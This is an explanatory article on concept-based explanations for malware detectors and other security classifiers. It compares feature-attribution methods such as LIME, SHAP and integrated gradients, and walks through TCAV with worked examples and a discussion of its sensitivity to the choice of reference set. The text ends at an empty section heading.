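# Concept-based explanations for malware detectors and other security classifiers

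## What are security classifiers and concept-based explanations?

A security classifier, or detector, is a model trained on a large set of labelled examples to classify an input as malicious or benign, or to assign it to a class of attack. The input can be a program, a stretch of network traffic, a piece of source code or a picture of a face. The detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1 with each label, but no reason for it. A concept-based explanation is an attempt to supply the reason in words an analyst would use, such as "this program injects code into another process", by finding a pattern inside the model that corresponds to those words. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, and work on malware detectors is still sparse.

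Security analysts want reasons for the alerts they handle. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, describe analysts who face hundreds or thousands of alerts. An explanation helps analysts confirm an alert faster. It also helps with the clean-up, because they need to know how an attacker got in to block the way back. Manual analysis is slow, and a single program can take an experienced analyst hours to weeks. Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting*, separate low-level explanations, which point to characteristics of the file, from high-level ones, which name malicious activities. Concept-based methods aim to provide high-level explanations.

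### What detectors receive

An input feature is one measured property or token that the model receives. The best-known hand-made feature set for Windows programs is EMBER. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released records of 1.1 million files in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows uses for programs and libraries. Their software records eight groups of properties from each file without running it (static analysis). Five groups come from parsing the file: general information such as its size, header fields, functions imported from system libraries, exported functions, and sections, which are the blocks that hold code and data. The other three need no parsing: a count of each byte value, a joint count of byte values and local entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), and statistics on readable strings.

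A model needs a fixed-length list of numbers, so the EMBER software hashes names into bins. Each imported function, written as a pair such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA, falls into one of 1,024 bins. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the scheme to 2,568 numbers per file and to 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. Other detectors use much less information. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Windows detector that receives only the names of up to 512 imported API functions (the services an operating system offers to programs), in order.

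Raw-byte detectors don't use hand-made properties. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) presents an early example, MalConv, which treats a program as a sequence that can exceed two million steps. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the development from MalConv to detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Android malware detectors usually receive a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission, calls a particular API function, or contains a particular network address. *DRMD* (2025) describes one such list, called Drebin, as the standard in the field. The version in *ADAPT* (2025) has 16,978 entries, while a compact alternative called Ramda has 379. *McNdroid* (2026) gathers fourteen kinds of information on 858,859 apps, including some kinds that are available only when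 the app runs.

Network security classifiers usually work on flows. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu et al., 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. CICFlowMeter, a common tool, reduces each flow to 80 statistics, such as its duration and the time between packets. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) found flows in 60% of the datasets it covered. Most packet-based datasets keep the raw packets, but some store headers and contents as ASCII text, which a language model can process as tokens. Detectors for source code also work on text tokens. Deepfake detectors receive the pixels of an image, often a face. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) analyses the internals of one such detector.

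Some of these inputs, such as Android permissions, are individually informative to a person, but a single byte or pixel is not. Detectors that use raw bytes or images therefore probably have the most to gain from higher-level explanations.

### One sample, from input features to a concept

In an invented example, a Windows program called invoice.exe imports about forty functions, including OpenProcess, VirtualAllocEx, WriteProcessMemory and CreateRemoteThread. One of its sections has an entropy of 7.6 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8, which often means the content is compressed or encrypted. A neural detector gives the file a score of 0.97, compared with an average of 0.50 over all files.

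A feature attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that produce such scores. For invoice.exe the result might divide the distance from 0.50 to 0.97 like this:

| Input feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Section with entropy 7.6 | +0.16 |
| Imports WriteProcessMemory | +0.13 |
| Imports CreateRemoteThread | +0.11 |
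| Imports VirtualAllocEx | +0.07 |
| Imports OpenProcess | +0.05 |
| Has a debug section | −0.05 |

(With a real EMBER vector the import rows would be numbered hash bins, and several functions can share a bin.)

An analyst who reads the four function names together will recognise a known technique, "code injection". This concept does not appear in the table. MITRE ATT&CK's *Process Injection* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how one process opens a handle to another with OpenProcess, allocates memory inside it with VirtualAllocEx, writes code there with WriteProcessMemory and starts that code with CreateRemoteThread. The code then runs inside a legitimate program, where security products may miss it.

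Analysts have a large shared vocabulary of this kind. Mandiant's free tool *capa* labels a program's capabilities by matching more than 890 expert-written rules against the program's API calls, constants and strings. These labels need care when the evidence is static. Švec, Balogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* that a program can import a function and never call it. Strictly, "code injection" for invoice.exe means that the program is able to inject code.

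### Layers and activations

Connecting the analyst's term to the detector requires examining the computation between input and score. A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Typically, a layer takes a vector of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation.

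Brahimi and colleagues' detector turns each function name in a file's import list into 128 numbers, then slides filters over windows of three, five and seven neighbouring names. After two more convolutional layers, it pools the results into 256 numbers, regardless of the list's length. The last two layers turn those numbers into a probability that the file is malware, and the detector labels the file as malware if the probability is 0.5 or higher.

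One can cut such a network at any layer. Write f for the whole detector, g for the part before the cut and h for the part after it:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here x is the input, g(x) is the activation, and h turns the activation into a decision. If the cut is after the pooling step, g reduces the import list of invoice.exe to 256 numbers, and h computes the decision from them. None of these numbers is labeled. If the network represents code injection at all, it may do so in one of them or in a combination of many.

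In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) use the same letters for an image classifier and split it just before the final layer. They report that in such models earlier layers respond to edges and textures, and deeper layers to recognisable parts of objects. This finding about image classifiers doesn't establish which layer of a malware detector, if any, would respond to code injection.

The split also works only if the detector is a neural network. Anderson and Roth's baseline detector, which outperformed MalConv on their data, was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees of if-then tests. Trees have no activations to search, so explaining them this way would first require a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce the detector's outputs, and the surrogate would have to be a neural network.

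### What counts as a concept

Several definitions of a concept are in use. The most formal comes from Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. For them a concept is any function c that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. For code injection, c(invoice.exe) would be 1. An extractor e then tries to recover the same number from the activation alone, so that e(g(x)) ≈ c(x). (Kůr and colleagues swap the letters g and h.)

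That definition is very permissive, since it includes functions that no analyst could name. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires a concept to be a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. Other work defines concepts in terms of the model's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, represents a concept as a direction in activation space that separates examples of the concept from random examples. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) uses a looser definition, a vector that represents the activations of the relevant inputs.

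A concept is a human-understandable property, usually spread over many input features, that an explanation ties to a pattern in the classifier's activations. A usable definition needs both the property and the pattern, but in practice either can be missing. An analyst may care about code injection when the activations don't encode it, perhaps because high entropy alone was enough to separate the classes in the training data. Or the activations may contain a strong recurring pattern, such as the traces of one compiler version, that nobody has a name for.

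### How the methods differ

Two questions sort most of the methods. Does the analyst name the concepts in advance, or does an algorithm discover them? And does the explanation come after training, added to a finished detector, or does the detector compute its verdict through the concepts from the start? Applied to invoice.exe, the combinations look like this:

| | Concepts named in advance | Concepts discovered |
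|---|---|---|
| **Added to a finished detector** | The analyst collects programs that inject code and tests whether the activations set them apart (TCAV). | An algorithm breaks the activations into recurring parts, and the analyst tries to name them (non-negative matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders). |
| **Built into the detector** | The detector first estimates "code injection" and other named properties, then computes the verdict from them (concept bottleneck models). | The detector learns typical patterns of its own and bases the verdict on how closely the program resembles them (prototype networks). |

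Naming concepts in advance requires labelled examples, which Bhusal and colleagues consider a serious limitation of TCAV. Some labels already exist for malware. Joyce and colleagues' dataset has 118 behaviour tags, derived from antivirus detections, across 733,142 files. But tags such as "ransomware" and "worm" are much broader than code injection, so an analyst who wanted the narrower concept would have to collect examples separately.

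Discovering concepts does not require such labels, but somebody has to inspect each pattern afterwards and decide what, if anything, to call it. Building concepts into a detector requires control over its design, and usually over its training, so an analyst who has bought a finished product cannot use this approach.

### Two other meanings of "concept"

The malware literature uses the same word in two unrelated ways, and a search for "concept" and "malware" will turn up plenty of both.

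In "concept drift", the concept is the statistical relation between inputs and labels, which changes over time. Attackers cause some of this drift deliberately by continually changing their methods to evade detection. Joyce and colleagues note that detectors perform worse on malware newer than the training period, and they collected an equal number of files in each of 64 weeks so that others could study the effect. *LAMDA* (2025) is a benchmark for the same problem on Android. This work doesn't involve naming a property such as code injection or looking inside the model.

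In logic-based "concept learning", a concept is a description of a class of things, built from fixed terms with operators such as "and", "not" and "has at least two". A learning algorithm searches for descriptions that fit the malicious files and exclude the benign ones. *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (2023) reports one that covers programs that can read another process's memory and contain a section that is both writable and executable. In a case study by Švec and colleagues on EMBER data, the learned descriptions had lower precision than the best machine-learning detectors, but security experts found them easy to interpret. Such a description is itself the classifier, so there are no activations behind it to explain. Švec and colleagues mention that activation patterns in a neural network could be matched to the terms of such a logical vocabulary, which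 would connect the logical sense of "concept" with the explanatory one.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and merely plausible if it only sounds right to the reader. In Delphi Scanner, a set of rules separate from the neural network reports "Process Injection" when a program imports at least two functions from a short list. Brahimi and colleagues designed these rules to have no influence on the network. For invoice.exe, the rules would name the right technique, but that explanation could still be unfaithful because the network's verdict might rest on other imports.

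## What do per-feature attributions leave unexplained?

Most explanations of security classifiers are feature attributions like the table for invoice.exe, which divided the detector's score among six input features. Such a table takes little computation to produce and shows an analyst which parts of the file to check. But it doesn't identify the file's behaviour, and it covers only one file. What the analyst can conclude from the scores depends on how the method computes them.

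### How the methods score input features

LIME changes one input many times and records how the classifier's output responds. For an HTTP request (the message a browser sends to a web server), it deletes random sets of words and runs the classifier on each damaged copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results. Write f for the classifier's score, u for the linear model and z for a damaged copy. LIME looks for the u that makes this sum as small as possible:

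Σ π(z) · (f(z) − u(z))²

LIME trains a small surrogate model, u, that approximates the classifier only near one input. The weight π(z) is largest for copies close to the original, so u has to match the classifier best there. LIME also limits the number of words u can use. The coefficients of u are the explanation.

SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats input features as players who share a payout, here the distance between the average score and the score for this input. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature i is then

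φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that lacks i. This is the average effect of adding feature i, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. The shares always add up to the full distance, as the six contributions for invoice.exe add up to 0.47. An exact calculation takes on the order of 2ᴹ evaluations, so the software approximates.

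Gradient methods need access to the network's weights. The simplest one computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with feature i. This can mislead when the score has levelled off, because a decisive feature may then have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids the problem by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input x:

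rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and distributes the score backwards through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

All of these methods return one number per input feature, and a single number can't show how features work together. Take two invented detectors that look at only two imports:

| Imports present | Score of detector A | Score of detector B |
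|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| WriteProcessMemory only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| CreateRemoteThread only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SHAP gives each import +0.20 under both detectors when a file with both imports is compared with a file that has neither. Detector A responds only to the combination, which is roughly what "code injection" means, while detector B adds a separate contribution for each suspicious name. An analyst who interprets these attributions as "code injection" would be about right for A but wrong for B.

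### How well the scores match the detector

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, made an early comparison of these methods on security models. They rebuilt four neural systems:

- Drebin+ detects Android malware from the Drebin list of yes-or-no features.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 properties of the document.
- DAMD detects Android malware from the raw sequence of instructions.
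- VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, which it reads in pieces of 50 tokens.

To each they applied gradients, IG, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a variant of LIME designed for security. Their main test removes the features with the highest scores, a few at a time, and tracks the detector's output. If the attribution is accurate, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. They also ran each method several times on the same input and measured how far the top features overlapped (the top 10, or the top 50 for DAMD). Averaged over the four systems, the results were:

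| Method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are unstable because they depend on random changes to the input. On DAMD, whose inputs can exceed 500,000 instructions, the explanations from two runs of SHAP barely overlapped (0.007). The same three methods often fail on benign files because they need some of the altered copies to switch class, and removing features from a benign app seldom makes it look malicious. Only about a third of the benign apps in Drebin+ produced enough such copies, and for one of them SHAP returned only zeros.

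Later work found the same overall ranking. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey; Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on system logs, PDF malware and manipulated images. It measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the drop in the model's output when that feature changes. IG averaged 0.777, LIME 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. The data behind the 2019 comparison have aged, though. In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) replaced DAMD's dataset of 2,123 apps with 17,549 newer ones because they found it too small and too old.

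An analyst who has bought a finished detector may not have the weights that IG and LRP require. To get around this, Warnecke and colleagues trained surrogate networks on the outputs of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ and explained the surrogates instead. On average, the surrogates shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. This was a closer match than the black-box methods achieved, but several of the top features were still wrong.

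### From a ranked list to a behaviour

Even an accurate attribution can only be as readable as the detector's input features. For malicious apps in Drebin+, the top features included the permission to send text messages. This fits FakeInstaller, a well-known malware family that secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers. Here the behaviour is easy to infer from the feature, so a concept would add little.

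Attributions for DAMD take much more work to interpret. For apps from the GoldDream family, the highlighted features were instructions such as "invoke-virtual" and "move-result-object", which occur in practically any Android program. The attribution had found the relevant code, but Warnecke et al. had to look up where the sequence sat to learn that it belonged to a function that intercepts incoming texts and calls and stores them for later upload to a server. In an example from He et al. with the same type of detector, the attribution was less useful. The detector was 100% confident that an app with 28,245 instructions was malware, but LIME's top ten instructions were scattered through the sequence and gave no clue to what the app did.

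VulDeePecker's attributions were even harder to use. Many highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which Warnecke and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. The system also replaces real values with placeholders, so the network received only "INT0" and "INT1" in place of buffer sizes of 50 and 100 characters. It couldn't have compared the sizes, but an analyst reading the source code may conclude that it detected the mismatch.

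Bhusal and colleagues studied the PDF case from the analyst's perspective. They trained a three-layer network on the 135 Mimicus features, with an accuracy of 0.996, and listed each explanation method's top ten features. LIME ranked the number of JavaScript elements first. IG and DeepLIFT, a method closely related to LRP, ranked the positions of images in the file in the top three places and had no JavaScript counts in their top ten. Occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time, ranked creation dates and page counts highly. Most lists also included features with no clear link to malice, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes.

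The researchers showed these lists to a security expert with more than ten years' experience in malware defence. The expert immediately said they would use only the methods that put image position at the top and discard the rest. They were intrigued by one of SHAP's features, a property of the author field, but wanted to know why it mattered, with real examples and an explanation in words. The first reaction is a warning about expert review, because the expert chose methods by how well they matched expectations, which measures plausibility. The preferred methods also scored well on faithfulness in this case, but the interview could not have established that.

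For detectors that watch a program run, even a perfectly faithful attribution can tell an analyst nothing about the program's behaviour. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, trained three kinds of neural network on recorded API calls from the AV-TEST dataset. They kept every part of each call: the function's name, its text and integer parameters, and the memory addresses and handles (references to open files, modules and other resources). Attribution showed that the models often relied on handles and addresses, which change from one run to the next. For example, a call that looks up the function CryptDeriveKey also records its module's address, 0x76520000, and an attribution could rank that number as the most important feature.

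It is less clear why the models use such values. An address might indirectly identify a particular system library, which would be real information, or it might reflect the machine used to record the sample, which would make it a shortcut. Either way, this is a problem for concept-based methods too, because a detector that decides mainly from addresses may have no "code injection" concept in its activations to find.

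### Keywords in web traffic

The master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025) shows how useful attributions can be, and also their limits. It examines two classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model. The security classifier takes an HTTP request and the sender's IP address and assigns one of 21 labels, mostly types of attack. Its private training set of 601,518 requests is very uneven, with 166,359 examples of code execution and 72 of trojans.

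This classifier had high accuracy in training but poor accuracy in testing. The test set was 258 requests that Marmello generated with language models and checked by hand. The artificial requests or overlapping labels may explain some of the poor result, since "injection" can cover both code execution and cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page). As a control, Marmello used a classifier that recognises which of six programming languages code is written in, which has a test accuracy above 0.999.

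LIME and SHAP found words in single examples that Marmello could act on. For the control, LIME picked out "def" in a Python function and "println", "void" and "public" in a Java one. Marmello then wrote a Python function with a variable called "end", which is a keyword in Ruby. Both methods identified "end" as the main evidence for Ruby, and it outweighed the Python punctuation that SHAP counted against Ruby. In some cases, replacing tabs with four spaces also changed the prediction substantially, although the training data contained both.

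The security classifier behaved similarly. It labelled one request as directory traversal, an attempt to reach files outside the permitted folder, when the correct label was remote file inclusion. LIME traced the error largely to the word "filename". When Marmello deleted the word, the prediction changed to "other", which was also wrong. For a request labelled as code execution, LIME gave almost all the weight to "php". That word shows that a PHP script is involved, which is true of much harmless traffic.

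These edits are stronger evidence than the scores alone because they test how changing the input affects the result. A developer can learn from them what to fix, and an attacker can learn what to change. But this evidence covers only the requests that Marmello tested.

Marmello averaged each word's scores over many inputs. For the control, this mostly failed. Across 360 pieces of code, the top words for Java included "rgbs" and "double", and "double" occurred only once. This is partly because a word that occurs once keeps its full score, while a common keyword's average is lowered by all the inputs where it hardly mattered. The averages for the security classifier looked more sensible, which Marmello attributes partly to the small test set. The top words included "alert" for cross-site scripting, "filename" for directory traversal, and "whoami", a command that shows the current user's name,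 for injection. For rare classes such as spyware, all the scores were close to zero.

Marmello concluded that both methods explain individual predictions well but do not capture the model's general behaviour. On the same two classifiers, TCAV produced little of use, while sparse autoencoders grouped some related tokens.

### Adding security knowledge to attributions

One response to unreadable features is to attribute the score to larger units. FINER, the system that He and colleagues built, lets a security expert choose the unit, for instance a whole function in a program. It then makes two changes:

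1. It fine-tunes the detector. In correctly detected malware, it removes the parts with the highest attributions and trains the detector to call the remainder benign. It also keeps those parts, replaces the rest with material from benign files, and trains the detector to call the result malicious. Altered versions of false alarms serve as further benign examples.
2. It combines several attribution methods at the level of functions. A method gets more weight for a given file if removing its top functions lowers the detector's score further.

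FINER was tested on DAMD, VulDeePecker and a Windows malware detector trained on about 48,000 files. For the Windows detector, masking the 25 functions that IG ranked highest lowered the malware score by 0.10 before fine-tuning and by 0.19 afterwards. Combining all six methods increased the drop to 0.21. Accuracy rose from 0.888 to 0.904.

Some of that gain is to be expected, because the fine-tuning trains the detector to do nearly what the test measures. A drop of 0.21 is also modest. Most of the score remained after the loss of 25 supposedly decisive functions, so the detector must have had plenty of other evidence, genuine or spurious.

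A separate test is more convincing. It used 13 files from three malware samples in which experts had marked the malicious functions. He and colleagues measured how well each tool's ranking separated those functions from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). FINER scored 44% higher on average than plain IG on the same type of detector, and 18% higher than DeepReflect, a specialised tool for locating malicious functions. In a file that steals passwords, the two functions FINER ranked highest were the ones that decrypt and save the stolen data. The analyst doesn't have to search the whole program, but still has to read those two functions and work out what they do.

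Another approach is to translate the top features into behaviours directly. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose a table, written independently by two people, that links features such as imported functions to MITRE ATT&CK techniques. For each file they would compare the techniques behind the top features with the techniques that capa's rules detect:

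C = 2 · (techniques in both sets) / (size of first set + size of second set)

Suppose the top features of invoice.exe point to process injection and packing, and capa reports process injection and keylogging. Then C = 2 · 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The paper proposes an experiment and has no results yet. According to the paper, a high score would show that an explanation is behaviourally plausible, not that the detector's decision was correct. The translation has the same weakness as the analyst's own reading of a list, because it would report "process injection" for both detector A and detector B.

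### What analysts ask for

Evidence on what security analysts want from explanations is limited. Another *SoK* survey (2022) reports that practitioners want high-performing systems that can also explain their decisions, and that industry has been slow to adopt machine learning for security. A 2019 survey of security operations centres by Crowley and Pescatore, which Bhusal and colleagues cite, found that analysts were hesitant to use explanations because they are complex and take extra time to investigate.

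Bhusal and colleagues interviewed four experts, including the one who examined the PDF lists. A specialist in network logs disagreed with half the methods about which event mattered most and asked how certain each ranking was. Two specialists in manipulated images examined heatmaps of important pixels. One saw little difference between normal and manipulated images, and both criticized the explanations. All four experts said current methods do not explain enough for real work. The researchers rated the explanations "low" for actionability in the log and image cases and "low to medium" for malware. Their example of an explanation that needs almost no expertise is telling the user to delete a program because it will leak what they type into a browser.

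Fraud analysts, who also review alerts, were somewhat more positive. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one said explanations helped show which data to look at further. Another double-checked every explanation but expected to work faster if they came to trust the explanations.

Besides named behaviours, the four security experts wanted examples, confidence levels and some proof that the explanation was valid. They were dissatisfied with attributions, but Bhusal and colleagues did not show them a concept-based explanation, so the interviews do not establish whether concepts would have served them better.

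## How can an analyst test a detector for a concept named in advance?

An analyst who suspects that a detector has learned to recognise code injection can test this with the standard method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The analyst needs a set of programs that show the concept, and the detector must be a neural network whose weights the analyst can read. TCAV works without retraining the detector, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the detector's labels or input features.

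TCAV separates two questions: whether the detector's activations distinguish programs that inject code from other programs, and whether that distinction affects the verdict. The answers can differ because a detector can encode a property without using it to reach a verdict.

### From examples to a score

As before, g is the part of the detector before the chosen layer and h is the part after it, so f(x) = h(g(x)). Here h returns the score for the malware class. The procedure has six steps:

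1. Collect programs that inject code (the concept examples) and a reference set of other programs, usually a random sample.
2. Run both sets through g and record the activations.
3. Fit a linear separator, such as a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. A simpler option is to subtract the mean reference activation from the mean concept activation.
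4. Take a set of malware samples and calculate how each one's malware score changes when its activation moves a small step along v.
5. Count the share of samples whose score rises. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new reference sets and test whether the score differs reliably from 0.5.

The separator's accuracy on held-out examples indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. If accuracy is close to chance, the analyst should not use v, because it has no clear meaning. Several layers are worth trying. In the image networks that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* examined, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier in deeper layers.

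The fourth step uses a directional derivative. For an activation a = g(x), a small step of size ε along v changes the score to approximately

h(a + εv) ≈ h(a) + ε ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Subtracting h(a) and dividing by ε gives the sensitivity of the score to the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v

The TCAV score for a set of samples X is then

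TCAV = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

### A worked example

In an invented detector, the activation has only two numbers. Programs that inject code have a mean activation of (3, 1), and the reference programs have a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). For a malware sample with gradient (0.5, 2), the sensitivity is S = 0.5 · 1 + 2 · 0 = 0.5. The table gives the results for four samples. Its last column uses a different reference set, with a mean of (3, 3).

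| Malware sample | Gradient | S, reference mean (1, 1) | S, reference mean (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 1) | −0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.2, −1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 |
| **TCAV score** | | **3/4** | **1/4** |

With the original reference set, a small step towards "code injection" raises the malware score for three of the four samples. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 have equal weight in this count, so it doesn't mean that code injection accounts for three quarters of the score. The count also describes only a small step, and the score might respond differently if the code injection disappeared altogether.

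The choice of layer can also force the result. If only one linear layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every file. The directional derivative along the concept vector then has the same sign for every file, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

Any two groups of files, even random ones, will produce a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* recommends training many, typically 500, each against a different random set. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed this test.

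The same paper tested TCAV in an experiment where the right answer was approximately known. It used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the image. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the image, and for cucumbers they relied on it more as the share of wrong captions rose. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. When 50 people were shown pixel attributions instead, they identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV on images, but captions and objects are much easier to separate than most malware behaviours.

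### How the reference set changes the answer

The drop from 3/4 to 1/4 in the worked example came entirely from changing the reference set. Suppose the second number in the activation tracks how heavily a file is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted to hide its contents. The concept examples are mostly unpacked, while the new reference set is packed malware. Much of that malware also injects code, so the two groups no longer differ in the first number. The difference between the means is (0, −2), so v becomes (0, −1), which means "less packed". An analyst who still calls this direction "code injection" would conclude that injecting code makes only one of the four samples look more malicious, rather than the three found with the original reference set.

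Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, describe this dependence mathematically. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the true mean activations of the concept and reference programs, Σ₁ and Σ₀ for their covariances (how the activations spread around those means), and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of examples. A CAV calculated as a difference of means then has

expected value = μ₁ − μ₀

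covariance = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

More examples reduce the covariance but leave the expected value unchanged. If the analyst draws every random set from the same packed malware, the CAVs will keep pointing towards "less packed". With enough runs the t-test will be significant, because it guards only against chance and not against a badly chosen pool.

Schnoor and colleagues also manipulated the TCAV scores of an image classifier by adjusting the CAV to push the sensitivities of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. This is a worst case for manipulation, because they optimised the vector itself and did not have to find real images that would produce it.

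Other weaknesses come from the activations. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs in image models can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with related concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the image. Position could matter just as much for malware, since a malicious routine can sit almost anywhere in a file. For entangled concepts, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* suggests a relative CAV, which separates one concept from another instead of from random examples. For instance, an analyst could use one to separate programs that inject code from programs that record keystrokes, and see which behavior matters more to the detector.

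### Variation between runs

Even with a well-chosen pool, each random sample gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under mild conditions and with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models supported this result. None of these models was a security classifier. The closest was a small network that predicts income from a table of personal attributes, because many malware detectors also take a fixed list of properties as input.

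The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often stops falling as N grows. Sample 4 in the worked example shows why. Its sensitivity is 0 when the reference mean is (3, 3). If the random sample has a mean of (2.99, 3) instead, the sensitivity becomes slightly positive and the TCAV score rises to 2/4. If the mean is (3.01, 3), the sensitivity becomes slightly negative and the score stays at 1/4. A larger random sample makes the error in the mean smaller, but the sign of the error, and therefore the score, still depends on chance.

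Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV score over many runs, each with a modest number of random examples, because the variance of an average over s independent runs falls as 1/s. An analyst who needs a stable concept direction, for instance to alter the model's activations, is better off putting all the random examples into one large run.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (*α-TCAV*, 2026) prefer a single large run for the TCAV score as well. Splitting a fixed number of examples across several runs makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. In their statistical model, if one CAV trained on all the examples gives a sample a positive sensitivity with probability 0.98, splitting them across four runs lowers that probability to 0.85.

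Their remedy is to replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

score = (1/m) Σ Φ(κ · S(xᵢ) / τᵢ)

Here m is the number of malware samples, and τᵢ is the standard deviation of S(xᵢ) across possible CAVs. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ controls how sharply it rises. If κ = 1 and the errors are normally distributed, each term estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A sample with a sensitivity of 0 counts as one half.

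If each number in the unscaled CAV varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the smoothed score for the worked example is about 0.78 with the original reference set and 0.375 with the packed one. The second score is midway between 1/4 and 2/4, the two values the ordinary count would alternate between. A smaller κ can give the same expected score as averaging several runs, with about a third less variance.

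Smoothing doesn't change what v means, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.375 remains. Schnoor and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment on bird photographs. Smoothing reduced the variance and barely changed the ranking of concepts, but scores could still differ considerably depending on whether the reference pooled all species or balanced them.

Computation time is another obstacle, because analysts may want to test dozens of concepts at many layers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) calculates the CAV by subtracting the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept examples. If the two sets in the worked example are equally large, the overall mean is (2, 1) and the result is (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0), which is half of (2, 0) and points in the same direction. The FastCAV direction also matches the SVM's under strong assumptions, including that both groups' activations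 are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction.

In tests on image models, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than an SVM and about as accurate. Its CAVs were also more stable. For ResNet50, CAVs from different random sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for the SVM (1 means the same direction). But FastCAV is a difference of means, so it depends on the reference set just as much.

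### TCAV on web traffic

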